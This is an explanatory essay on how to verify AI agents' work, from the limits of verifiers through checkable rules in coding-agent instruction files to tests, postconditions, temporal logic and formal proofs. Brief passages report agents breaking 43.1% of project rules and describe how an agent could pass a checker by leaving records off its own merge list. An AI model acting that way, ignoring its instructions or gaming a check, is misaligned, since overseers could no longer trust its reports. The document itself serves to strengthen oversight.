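A judge function for addresses is easy to write because the manager and her staff can agree on a rule, but agreeing on a rule for tact is harder. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that such disagreement rules out a perfect verifier. The proof depends on the verifier receiving only the instruction and the result.

Suppose Priya in the sales team finds an email tactful, while her colleague Mark finds the same email condescending. If a verifier has only the instruction to judge the email by, it must give the same verdict for both readers, so it will be wrong by either Priya's standard or Mark's. A more capable model would have the same problem if nothing in its input distinguished the two readers. The problem is that the set of acceptable emails depends on the reader, not that the set is large, since a verifier can pass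 a thousand different emails.

The formal version of the argument measures how much of the output the instruction determines. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the desired output Y before anyone reads the instruction X, counted in bits, and let I(X;Y) be the number of bits that reading it removes. The reliability ceiling is R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), and the rest divides into two gaps:

1 − R* = δr + δu

The resolvable gap δr comes from missing facts that someone could supply, and the subjective gap δu comes from judgements that have no fixed answer. Suppose the output is uncertain by 10 bits. If the instruction removes 6 of them and answers to further questions would remove another 3, then R* is 0.6, δr is 0.3 and δu is 0.1. These numbers are illustrative because, according to the paper, nobody can observe the quantities directly.

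In these terms, the request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] has a resolvable gap, and a verifier given the instruction and the user's answers can check the output exactly. The paper classes creative writing and open-ended advice as unverifiable because their gap is subjective and no extra context would close it.

The proposition that no perfect verifier exists whenever δu is above zero needs a slightly stronger condition, which is that evaluators differ in what they accept. The gap δu reflects differences in what they would produce themselves. Priya and Mark might write quite different emails and still accept each other's, and then one verifier could satisfy both.

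When people disagree about whether an email is tactful, no verdict can be right for all of them. If 90% of the sales team would find an email tactful, a verifier that passes it is right for 90% of them, and no single verdict could do better. If the team is evenly split, any verdict is wrong for half of it. A check on tact could therefore be quite useful for emails that nearly everyone would judge alike, and close to useless for the rest.

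The manager can reduce the disagreement by deciding whose judgement counts. If only her own opinion matters, the differences between Priya and Mark no longer affect the verdict, but the verifier still needs information about what she would think. She can supply some of it in advance, for example that the email must not name whoever created the duplicates. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* likewise counts a user's style preferences among the facts that someone could supply. It recommends leaving the subjective part of a task to a human evaluator, so here the manager would read the email before it goes out.

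### The manager's instruction, sorted

The table applies the questions to everything the manager asked for and to two requirements she didn't state: that the email reach nobody else and that order histories survive. "Don't break anything" takes up the last two rows.

| Requirement | Evidence that settles it | Standard | Who or what can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent merges exactly the records that her rule counts as duplicates | Final database and backup | Agreed, once she approves a rule | A program |
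| Each merged record really belongs to one customer | Sometimes nothing in the database | A matter of fact, though perhaps nobody knows it | A person with other evidence, on a sample |
| Each merged record has the latest address | Final database and backup | Agreed: the newest date | A program |
| The backup is complete before the first change | Order of events in the server's log | Agreed | A program |
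| The sales team receives the email | One event in the mail log | Agreed | A program |
| Nobody else receives it | One event could refute it, but only a complete mail log confirms it | Agreed | A program, before sending |
| The email is short | Text of the email | Agreed, once she sets a limit | A program |
| The email is tactful | Text of the email | Judgement | The manager, perhaps with a model's help |
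| The email describes the changes correctly | Text of the email and a comparison of the database before and after | Agreed for figures, less so for what to mention | A program for figures, a model or person for the rest |
| Order histories survive and the rest of the database stays the same | Final database and backup | Agreed, once she lists the permitted changes | A program |
| Nothing outside the database breaks | Some logs, and often nothing | Unclear | Mostly the people affected |

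The first two rows separate whether the agent followed the manager's rule from whether the rule is right about the customers. The word "duplicate" had combined these two questions. No log of the agent's work can settle the second, because the answer depends on a missing fact about the customers.

The manager would probably also agree that the result shouldn't depend on the order in which the agent reads the records, which, unlike the other requirements, takes several runs to check. An agent that judges similarity without a fixed rule might match record A with B and B with C, but not A with C, and end up with different customers depending on which record it starts with. A checker can run the agent on two copies of the database, with the records shuffled in one, and compare the results. As with the loan applications, it should also run the agent twice on the same order to see how much the results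 vary by chance.

### Splitting "don't break anything"

A program can check the database part of "don't break anything" from a single run, because the backup preserves the starting state. The manager lists what may change, and the program confirms that everything else is identical to the backup. She would let the agent merge duplicate records and move their orders to the surviving record. Every order must still exist, with the same contents, and must belong to the record that replaced its old owner. Counting the orders isn't enough, because an agent could assign all of Tom Lee's purchases to Ann Lee without changing the total.

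With such a list, the manager doesn't have to imagine every way the agent could damage the database, because the program flags any change she didn't permit. She will probably forget to list some harmless changes. For instance, if the database updates a "last modified" date whenever someone edits a record, the first comparison will fail a good merge. She can then add the date to the list. False rejections like this are annoying but visible, which makes them easier to correct than false acceptances.

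The comparison can't detect problems outside the database. For example, the accounts department's invoicing program may keep its own list of customer numbers, including four hundred that the merge has just retired. Those invoices would fail at the end of the month, long after the database had passed its check. A delivery company may also have an older export of the records, and a salesman may have customer numbers in a private spreadsheet.

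The manager can make some of these effects observable by preparing for them. She can run the invoicing program against a merged copy of the database, log every connection the agent makes to other systems, and block all connections except those to the database and the mail server. Blocking connections replaces a vague requirement with a stricter one that a program can check, but it only limits what the agent does directly. It doesn't prevent problems with the salesman's spreadsheet, which the agent never touched but which stopped matching the database once the merge was done. The manager will learn about the mismatch only if she asks him or he calls the wrong customer.

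## How many written instructions can be turned into checks

The manager's instruction is an invented example, so we can't generalise from the fact that a program alone can check seven of its eleven requirements. Researchers have counted real instructions mainly in the standing instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. These files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sit in a project's main folder, and the agent reads them before it starts work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one such file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

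Much of the text in these files isn't instructions. Zarzycki used language models to split it into 341,852 statements. In the average project, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% described the project, and 17.6% were references, such as commands and pointers to other documents. The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand before looking at the models' answers, and even with references left out, the two sets of labels differed on nearly one statement in five. The count of rules is therefore uncertain, and so is any estimate of the share that can be checked.

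### Rules that name everything a check needs

*ActPlane* includes a survey of the instruction files in 64 popular projects, taken in May 2026. Models extracted 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 were rules. They labelled each rule by the evidence a check would need, and people then reviewed a sample of 100 statements.

| Evidence needed | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let" |
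| One event | 29% | "Never push to main directly" |
| Several events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing" |
| Judgement alone | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes" |

A program could observe the evidence for the first three groups, which make up 83% of the rules, or 1,127 of them. It would often still not know what to look for. To check that an agent ran the full test suite, for example, the program needs to know which command runs the tests in this project, and the rule doesn't name it. Only 26.4% of the observable rules named every command, path and pattern involved. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether someone had approved an update. The share of all rules that can become checks from their text alone is therefore:

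1,127 × 0.264 ≈ 298 rules

298 ÷ 1,361 ≈ 22%

Rules about several events are the hardest to turn into checks, because 95% of them depend on facts missing from the text, compared with 58% of rules about file contents.

Most of the gap between 83% and 22% can be closed, since the missing facts are usually somewhere in the project. An agent can look up the test command in the project's configuration, and a person can confirm that it found the right one. Likewise, none of the seven checks for the manager's instruction follows from her words alone, because a programmer would first have to find out who is on the sales team, which log records the backup, and so on.

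Even 22% is a little high, because the survey counts "Prefer const over let" as a rule that needs no further facts. In JavaScript, `const` declares a variable that the program can't reassign, and `let` declares one that it can. A script that rejected every `let` would reject code that has to reassign a variable, so whoever writes the check must decide what "prefer" allows. A sensible check would flag `let` only where the program never reassigns the variable.

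### From rules to working scripts

Voria et al. went a step further and had a model write the checks. They started with 621 versions of instruction files, from which a model extracted 14,902 possible instructions. They then applied three criteria in turn:

1. **Explicit.** The file states the instruction directly and clearly, so that nobody has to infer it from an example. This left 10,324 instructions, or 69.3%.
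2. **Actionable.** The instruction describes something concrete that an agent can do. This left 8,726, or 58.6%.
3. **Observable.** The agent's changes to the project show whether it complied. This left 6,552, or 44.0%.

The last figure is too high because the model often labeled instructions observable when they weren't. In a sample that one researcher checked by hand, only 27.7% of the genuine instructions met all three criteria.

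For each of the 6,552 instructions, a model then wrote ten candidate scripts and ten test pairs. Each test pair consists of two invented commits (saved sets of changes), one that follows the instruction, for example by writing method names in camel case, as in `sendInvoice`, and one that breaks it. A script gets the pair right if it passes the first commit and fails the second. Voria et al. ran every script on every pair, which makes 100 trials per instruction. They accepted a script if it got at least two pairs right and another script got at least 60% of the same pairs right. They first tried to require exact agreement between scripts, but it almost never occurred in a pilot.

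This procedure produced an accepted script for 4,123 instructions, 62.9% of those the model had called observable. It covered more than superficial rules, such as those about formatting, though the researchers had worried it wouldn't. It succeeded for 72.5% of instructions about a project's architecture and 67.5% of those about testing, but only 48.5% of those about security. Instructions without an accepted script may still be checkable. For 997 of them, the best script did well enough on the test pairs, but no other script agreed with it.

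An accepted script can still be wrong. In a spot check of 94 scripts, 67 did what they were meant to do. The most common mistake was to treat an example as the requirement. If a file gives one file name to illustrate a naming convention, the script may accept only that name.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many instructions ended up with a correct script:

4,123 ÷ 14,902 ≈ 28% with an accepted script

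28% × 67/94 ≈ 20% with a correct one

The real share could be lower, because some of these scripts belong to instructions that a person wouldn't have called observable. But the scripts came from a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and a stronger one would probably do better. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to extract 1,759 rules from the contributor guidelines of 12 projects. Of these, 989 (56%) concerned something a program could inspect. After dropping rules that were optional or outside an agent's control, the researchers had 823 left, and the model wrote a checker for each. Two experienced programmers reviewed 150 of these checkers and accepted 87.2%.

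Dang et al. also tested each checker on three invented cases: one that satisfied the rule, one that violated it, and one where it didn't apply. The third case matters because 62.3% of the scripts that Voria et al. accepted returned a pass when a commit contained nothing relevant. Voria et al. dealt with this afterwards by running each script only on commits that changed a relevant type of file.

Both groups then used their scripts to measure whether agents follow the rules. Voria et al. found at least one suitable commit for 2,053 instructions. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions every time, 37.3% never, and the rest some of the time. The typical instruction had only three suitable commits, but the split remained among instructions with at least five. Faulty scripts may explain part of this split. A script that requires the file name from an example could fail every commit, making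 it look as if the agent had completely ignored the instruction.

Dang and colleagues found similar overall compliance in a controlled test. Four models broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work, even though more than 80% of their fixes solved the programming problem. The agents had a link to the rules and an explicit request to read them, but searched for them in only 28.9% of runs.

### Where a program gives way to a model

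Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, presents a tool that turns instruction files into checks and illustrates it with the file for VS Code, a widely used code editor from Microsoft. Four rules from that file show how the method of checking changes with the rule:

| Rule for VS Code | How the tool checks it |
|---|---|
| Never use the command `npm run compile` | It intercepts the command before it runs |
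| Put parentheses around a function's parameter only when necessary | It searches the grammatical structure of the code |
| Keep files in the permitted subfolders of `workbench` | It compares each file's location with a list |
| Don't use another component's storage keys just to change that component | A model reads the code and issues a warning |

The last rule concerns the names under which parts of the editor store their settings. A program can list every place where the code uses such a name, but it can't easily determine which component the setting belongs to, or whether the programmer used the setting as a shortcut instead of writing a proper interface between two components. A model can make a reasonable guess at both, but it may be wrong, so the tool warns the agent instead of blocking the change.

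The project could make this rule checkable by a program if it started each setting's name with the name of the component that owns it. A script could then flag any component that used another's settings. This check would be stricter than the rule because it would also flag uses that had a good reason, so the developers would have to approve exceptions.

A rule can also be easy to check but ambiguous. Sharma's example is "Use pnpm", where pnpm is a program for installing software packages. The tool applies this strictly and blocks three rival programs throughout the project, though the developer may have meant only one folder. Sharma accepts such false rejections because developers can correct them by making the instruction more precise.

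Sharma also applied the tool to 12 Python projects. It produced 788 checks, of which only 93 (12%) relied on a model's judgement. The projects had no instruction files, so a model wrote them from existing documentation and configuration, and was told to include only explicit rules that those documents supported. Programmers writing their own instruction files don't have that restriction, so the share of checks that rely on a model's judgement is probably higher for ordinary files.

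Some requirements need a program and a model together. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected 707 instructions from 50 agent applications, not all of them for programming, and extracted 8,415 constraints. They assigned each constraint to one of three methods:

- **Code** checks what a simple program can find in the response, such as a keyword or a format.
- **A model** judges constraints that depend on meaning, such as tone or relevance.
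- **A mixed method** has a model find the relevant part of the response and a program test it. If an abstract must have at least 100 words, for example, the model picks out the abstract and the program counts its words.

The mixed method is only as reliable as the model's part in it. If the model picks out the introduction by mistake, the program will count the wrong words. The manager could use the same method to check the figures in her email. A model would find the sentence that states how many records the agent merged, and a program would compare the number with the database.

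Qi and colleagues also sorted the constraints by subject, and those about meaning outnumbered those about format or the use of tools. The meaning group includes required keywords, which a program can find, so its size doesn't show that most constraints need a model to check them.

### Why the percentages differ

Security rules have the lowest percentage. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 CLAUDE.md files and found that about 4–16% of their security rules match a control built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a user can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking the command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no match because the built-in controls work on commands and file locations, not on the contents of a commit. A separate program that scans commits for passwords could cover much of that rule,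 so Yan's percentage depends as much on the available controls as on the rules.

The other counts depend on similar choices:

| Source | Starting point | Evidence available | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ActPlane* | 1,361 rules | Files, commands and other events | A program could observe the evidence | 83% |
| *ActPlane* | 1,361 rules | Files, commands and other events | The text also names everything to look for | 22% |
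| Voria et al. | 14,902 possible instructions | Changed files, commit message and branch name | A model says all three criteria hold | 44% |
| Voria et al. | 14,902 possible instructions | Changed files, commit message and branch name | An accepted script exists | 28% |
| Voria et al. | 14,902 possible instructions | Changed files, commit message and branch name | The script is correct (estimate) | 20% |
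| Dang and colleagues | 1,759 contributor rules | Files, commits and a log of the whole run | A program could inspect the evidence | 56% |
| Sharma | 788 checks | Files, commands and links between files | The check needs no model | 88% |
| Yan | Security rules in 481 files | What the built-in controls can recognise | A control matches the rule | 4–16% |

The percentages depend on what is counted in the denominator. The 22% in *ActPlane* is a share of rules, and as a share of all 2,116 statements it would be 14%. Sharma's 88% leaves out any rule for which the tool produced no check. Definitions also differ. Voria et al. rejected 31% of their possible instructions as not explicit, whereas Zarzycki's models classed only 3.5% of directives as vague. Both results can hold, because an instruction can be clear from an example without the file stating it.

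Much of the gap between the 83% in *ActPlane* and the 44% in Voria et al. probably comes from the available evidence, since Voria et al. had no log of the commands that agents ran. A checker that could read only file contents would see the evidence for just 38% of the rules in *ActPlane*. Dang and colleagues, who recorded everything their agents did, found that 50.3% of the violations occurred before the agent prepared its final commit. With a full log, someone can therefore check far more of the same instructions than with the final result alone.

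The standard of success also varies, from evidence that a program could observe to a working script. Even a correct script may be unusable at first. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that many rules restricting dependencies between parts of a program are already broken when they are written. Some describe a goal, such as phasing out an old component. If a rule forbids a dependency that forty older files already contain, a script that checks the whole project will fail every piece of the agent's work. The script needs either a list of known exceptions or a comparison of the code before and after the agent's changes.

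### Instructions outside programming

Counts from programming probably overstate how many instructions can be turned into checks in most other work. A programmer's work consists largely of text files, with a history of every change, and programmers have spent decades building tools to inspect them. A salesman who promises to be more patient on the phone leaves no comparable record.

However, the share of checkable rules in an instruction file can understate how much a project checks. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists it as a common mistake to repeat rules that a linter or similar tool already checks, because the repetition takes up the agent's attention for little benefit. A project that follows this advice removes its most checkable rules from the file, so their share falls even though the project checks just as much as before.

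Researchers can also choose instructions because they are easy to check. They did this for IFEval, a 2023 test that Qi and colleagues describe as the most widely used test of whether models follow instructions. One of its tasks is to write an email of at least 500 words that includes "correlated" and "experiencing". A short program can check every such requirement, so the checkable share is 100% by design. IFEval made models easier to compare, but its instructions are not a sample of what people ask for, and an insulting email could pass this check.

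GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 87.0 on IFEval but satisfied only 58.5% of the constraints that Qi and colleagues collected from real applications. The instructions from real applications were also far longer, averaging 1,723 words, so IFEval's choice of checkable requirements explains only part of the difference.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for office work, medicine or law. The closest substitute is the study of job tasks by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, but a model's rating of the task "drafting correspondence" doesn't show how many requirements in a particular request a program could check. Counts of written instructions also miss unwritten wishes. A company that wants a figure for its own work could take a hundred instructions that its staff recently gave to agents, split them into requirements, and record what evidence exists for each requirement and who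 would have to supply the missing facts.

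## Writing exact checks: tests, state checks and formal specifications

Once someone has found the evidence for a requirement, a programmer still has to choose the form of the check. Lahiri divides the work into specifying what should be true and then establishing, by testing or proof, whether it is. The options below start with those that take the least effort and end with those that give the strongest guarantees.

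| Form of check | What a pass means | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example test | The program gives the right output for this input | A few minutes per example | All other inputs |
| Final-state check | This result is right in the places examined | Access to the application's data | How the agent got there |
| Postcondition | This result has the required relation to its input | A general rule, which is easy to get wrong | Whatever the rule leaves out |
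| Rule about order | The events in this log came in a permitted order | A complete log that the agent can't edit | Whether each event achieved anything |
| Machine-checked proof | The rule holds for every permitted input | A long formal text | Whether the rule is the one people wanted |

### Testing one example at a time

To test "keep each customer's latest address", a programmer can invent a tiny database in which Jane Smith appears twice, and state what the merge must return:

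```
before = [
  ("Jane Smith", "jane@example.com", "12 Mill Street", "2024-03-02"),
  ("Jane Smith", "jane@example.com", "4 Station Road", "2026-05-19"),
]
assert merge(before) == [
  ("Jane Smith", "jane@example.com", "4 Station Road", "2026-05-19"),
]
```

The word `assert` stops the program with an error unless the statement after it is true. The manager could probably read this test without knowing how to program. But a script that always keeps the last record it reads would also pass, and catching that mistake requires a second test with the records swapped.

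Other mistakes depend on details nobody thought to include in an example. If the real database stores dates in the form 19/05/2026 and the script compares them as text, it will treat 2/03/2024 as the later date, because "2" comes after "1". The test above can't reveal this because its dates start with the year, so they sort correctly even as text.

A test also runs on invented records rather than real ones. That is enough for a script, which will treat the real records the same way. But if the agent merges records itself and decides case by case, handling two invented Jane Smiths correctly is little evidence that it will handle the four thousandth real customer correctly, so a check has to examine the real result.

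### Reading the final state

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built final-state checks for 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs and creative software. For each application, an agent wrote commands that report the application's state as structured data. The commands read whichever source is most reliable, such as a saved file, a settings database or an interface the application offers to other programs. The researchers then assembled 1,000 tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each.

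Checks that read the data directly catch errors that barely show on a screen. For example, if an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the sheet will look almost right, but a program that reads the cells will find both values in one and the other empty. Coded checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 finished runs, while a model that judged from screenshots and the agent's own record of its steps matched them on 95.

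The checks needed several rounds of repair to reach that accuracy. After they had passed their own tests, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each check's verdict with a model's. The check was at fault in 76 runs, about one in six. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of these within three rounds, and agreement with people on the 120 runs rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The model was a less accurate judge than the checks, but its disagreements with them helped locate the faults.

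The agent's score on a task is the share of checks that pass. GPT-5.4 averaged 88.4% but passed every check on only 68.3% of tasks. A developer can train on a partial score, but the manager needs every check to pass, because she wouldn't accept a merge that kept every address and lost the orders.

Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks because each had a criterion that no program could fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two particular boxes. They had already filtered the proposed tasks, partly by whether a program could inspect the outcome, so the share of desktop tasks that can't be fully checked this way may be higher than 17 in a thousand.

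Final-state checks don't test the agent's method, which is sometimes an advantage. Wei and colleagues could use the same checks for agents that click through windows and agents that type commands. On 343 tasks suitable for both, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% by clicking, in 622 seconds on average, and 67.2% by typing, in 141 seconds. Final-state checks are unsuitable for instructions such as "back up first", which specify the method.

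How long such a check takes to write depends mostly on the application. The manager's database is built to answer queries, so a programmer could write her checks in an afternoon. Checks for a program that keeps its data in an undocumented format might take weeks.

### Stating the rule in general

A check on the manager's final database can't use a list of correct answers, because nobody has one. It needs a postcondition that relates the merged records to the backup. Let M be the set of merged records. For each merged record m, let S(m) be the backup records with the same name and email address, which is the manager's rule for a duplicate. The address requirement then becomes:

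∀m ∈ M ∃r ∈ S(m): address(m) = address(r) ∧ ∀s ∈ S(m): date(s) ≤ date(r)

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∈ means "in" and ∧ means "and". In words, every merged record has the same address as some backup record for that customer, and the customer has no backup record with a later date than that one.

This rule works on any database in which every backup record has a date. That requirement is a precondition, meaning it must hold before the work starts. The precondition and the rule together are called a contract. If the precondition fails, the agent hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, and someone has to decide what to do with undated records. Writing the rule out also exposes a case the manager never considered, in which two records share the newest date. The formula accepts either address, but she may want a different rule for ties.

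The checker must work out S(m) from the backup. If the checker relied on the agent's list of the records it merged, the agent could leave Jane Smith's newest record off the list, keep her old address and pass.

A program can check a contract every time it runs. Lahiri notes that this covers more than testing beforehand, but it takes some extra computing time and finds an error only after it has occurred. That is soon enough for the nightly merge, as long as the script works on a copy and replaces the live database only after the contract holds.

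### Rules that accept too much

A specification can be wrong in the same two directions as a verifier. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never rejects correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. An unsound specification therefore causes false rejections, and an incomplete one causes false acceptances. (Researchers who build program verifiers often use "sound" differently, for a tool that never approves a faulty program.)

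Lahiri's example of an incomplete specification is for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. A model, GPT-4, had written two conditions in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover:

1. For every x, if x is in the result, then x is in both lists.
2. The result contains no element twice.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". But an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. With an empty result, no x is ever in the result, so the statement holds whatever the lists contain. The repair is to replace "if … then" (written ⟹) with "if and only if" (written ⟺), which also requires that every element found in both lists be in the result. Here is how the two versions treat some possible results for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]:

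| Result | With ⟹ | With ⟺ |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | pass | pass |
| [3, 2] | pass | pass |
| [2] | pass | fail |
| [ ] | pass | fail |
| [2, 5] | fail | fail |

Both versions accept [3, 2], which is correct unless the user cares about the order.

An automatic procedure found the fault that the reviewers had missed. It starts from a set of tests, each pairing an input with its correct output. A specification is sound with respect to these tests if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, the procedure alters the outputs and counts how often the specification rejects the altered pairs. Across the evaluation, such measurements revealed three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications, which came from copying errors.

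These measurements are only as reliable as the tests and altered outputs they use. If every altered output contains an implausible number such as 977, almost any specification will score well. Lahiri says the altered outputs should resemble errors that people and models actually make (surely including returning nothing).

The postcondition for addresses has the same hole as the Dafny example. It says something about every merged record, so a merge that deleted all the customers would satisfy it. The manager needs a second clause, in which B is the set of backup records and ∃! means "there is exactly one":

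∀b ∈ B ∃!m ∈ M: b ∈ S(m)

Every backup record must now belong to exactly one merged record. This clause rejects both an empty database and one that still has two records for Jane Smith under the same email address. It does not cover phone numbers, which need a separate rule.

### How well models write specifications

Few people enjoy writing such formulas, so it's natural to ask a model to write them. According to Lahiri, model-written postconditions caught only about one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of faults from large Java projects. Some of those bugs had escaped Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from a program's behavior as it runs. Daikon relies on that behavior alone, whereas a model can also use a written description of what the program should do.

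*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a stricter test. They had to write a precondition and a postcondition for each of 2,347 short programming problems, from the description alone. A specification passed only if it accepted every valid case collected for the problem and rejected every invalid one, over 200 cases on average. The best model, GPT-5-mini, wrote passing specifications for 48.6% of the problems.

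Most of the specifications were too loose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications accepted all the valid cases for 88.0% of problems but rejected all the invalid ones for only 54.6%. Some specifications were too strict. One problem asks for every full stop in an internet address to be replaced with "[.]", so that 1.1.1.1 becomes 1[.]1[.]1[.]1. One model solved the problem correctly but specified that the result must not contain a full stop. Since "[.]" contains one, that specification rejects every correct answer.

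Models were much better at solving these problems than at specifying them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's programs passed on 91.3% of the problems and its specifications on 41.8%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that good code need not reflect a deep understanding of what the program is for, but the results only partly support that. In the two models whose errors the researchers classified, about half of the failures concerned the type or permitted range of the inputs, which a solver can often ignore. The all-or-nothing scoring also widens the gap. With partial credit, Claude's specifications scored 91.3% and its programs 95.4%.

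Scores were lower on real software, where the best result on 500 reported issues from large Python projects was 20.2%, by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Here the models more often rejected some valid behaviour than accepted some invalid behaviour. Part of the difficulty was connecting the specification to the existing code. When the researchers supplied that connection, which they could do for 198 issues, GPT-5-mini's score on those issues rose from 24.2% to 59.6%.

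All these models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. An imperfect specification can still help choose among several candidate programs. When Chen and colleagues used model-written specifications this way, the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B's first choice was correct rose from 71.2% to 73.9%. Errors in a specification matter less here than in acceptance, because a specification that is too strict may still rank the right program first, whereas an acceptance check would reject it.

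### Writing rules about order

"Back up first" relates events to one another, and a postcondition that sees only the backup and the merged database can't express it. Temporal logic can. It extends ordinary logic with a few symbols for time, and each formula is true or false of a whole sequence of events, such as a log. Let c stand for "the agent changes a customer record" and b for "the backup is complete". The manager's rule is then:

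¬c U b

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the agent doesn't change a customer record until the backup is complete. Precisely, the formula is true of a log if b holds at some entry and c holds at no earlier entry. There is also a weaker "until", written W, which doesn't require the second event to happen:

| Log | ¬c U b | ¬c W b |
|---|---|---|
| Backup completes, then record changes | true | true |
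| Backup starts, record changes, backup completes | false | false |
| The agent does nothing | false | true |

She needs the version with U because it combines the safety and liveness parts of her rule. This combination is (¬c W b) ∧ ◇b, where ◇ means "at some point".

A program that checks this rule is short because it only has to track whether the backup has completed. The run fails if a change comes before the backup has completed, or if the run ends without a backup. The program could even block the early change.

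Few rules need a formula written from scratch. For *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected 555 specifications and found that 92% fitted one of eight patterns. Five of the patterns cover most of what the manager might want. In the formulas, □ means "always" and → means "if … then".

| Pattern | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
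| Absence | The agent never emails a customer (e) | □¬e |
| Universality | The order table is always readable (p) | □p |
| Existence | The agent emails the sales team at some point (s) | ◇s |
| Response | After every failed merge (f), the agent restores the backup (r) | □(f → ◇r) |
| Precedence | No record changes before the backup is complete | ¬c W b |

The other three limit how often something may happen or extend precedence and response to chains of events. Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the log it applies to. The scope can be the whole log, the part before or after an event, the part between two events, or the part from one event until another, even if the second never happens. The manager may want to forbid her staff from editing customer records between the backup and the end of the merge, since restoring the backup would erase their edits. She can express this rule as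 the absence pattern with a "between" scope.

Dwyer and colleagues drew their examples from the verification of systems with a limited number of states, so the 92% may not hold for office work. But the patterns let a programmer write such a rule by choosing a pattern and a scope, then specifying which log entries count as each event.

Identifying the log entries is usually the harder part. In the *ActPlane* survey, 95% of the rules about several events depended on facts missing from their text. The log entry for the manager's b must show that a backup of the customer table, made for this task, has finished. An empty file with the right timestamp would still satisfy the formula, so the checker should also restore the backup to a spare database and count the records.

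### Proving a rule for every input

A proof covers every possible input. For the nightly script, it would show that for any database, if the precondition holds when the script starts, the postcondition holds when it ends. Lahiri's example of proof in practical use is 3DGen, a system in which models translate the prose standards for network messages into a specialised formal language. A verified compiler then turns the formal version into code that reads such messages safely. 3DGen has produced code for 20 formats, including some that web browsers use constantly. Proof is useful here because attackers can send such code any input they like.

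Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Prove2Me* that volunteers needed about eighteen months to check a single theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze in Lean, a language and proof checker. They add that AI agents have greatly reduced this effort.

Formal proofs are still long. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version the de Bruijn factor. Some of the extra length comes from steps that people never write down. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a proof that relies on a computer being able to quickly evaluate a formula made of two simple operations on binary digits. This is so obvious that an earlier post on the same blog left it out, but proving it in Lean is very complicated. Checking a formal proof can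 also take a lot of memory. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes checking Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran out of memory at first and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What the proof checker can't confirm

In November 2026, AI models settled a question that computer scientists had pursued since the 1970s. It concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. A shortcut computes the determinant in only thousands of steps, but nobody had found a comparable one for the permanent. The statement VP ≠ VNP means that no such shortcut exists for the permanent using only additions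 and multiplications, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains.

Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs on the same day, both with Lean versions. Anthropic's proof shows that a table with n rows needs at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) steps, where Ω means "at least some constant times". This number outgrows every polynomial, because a polynomial such as n⁵ equals 2^(5 log n), with logarithms to base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

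Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that this statement matches what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the 70-page paper and the Lean version, which runs to roughly 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). A reader can rely on Lean to check the steps of the proof, but has to read the theorem and every definition it uses, such as those of a permanent, a computation and its number of steps.

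Suppose the definition of a computation accidentally allowed additions but not multiplications. No computation of any length could then produce even ad + bc, so the theorem would be true and easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, even though this wouldn't be the theorem anyone cared about. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this danger specification risk and leave it to people to guard against.

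Some wrong statements come to light when attempts to prove them fail. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but uses a number type that includes 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it. A statement that is too strong tends to be caught this way, but one that is too weak can be proved and accepted, much as reviewers accepted the loose Dafny specification.

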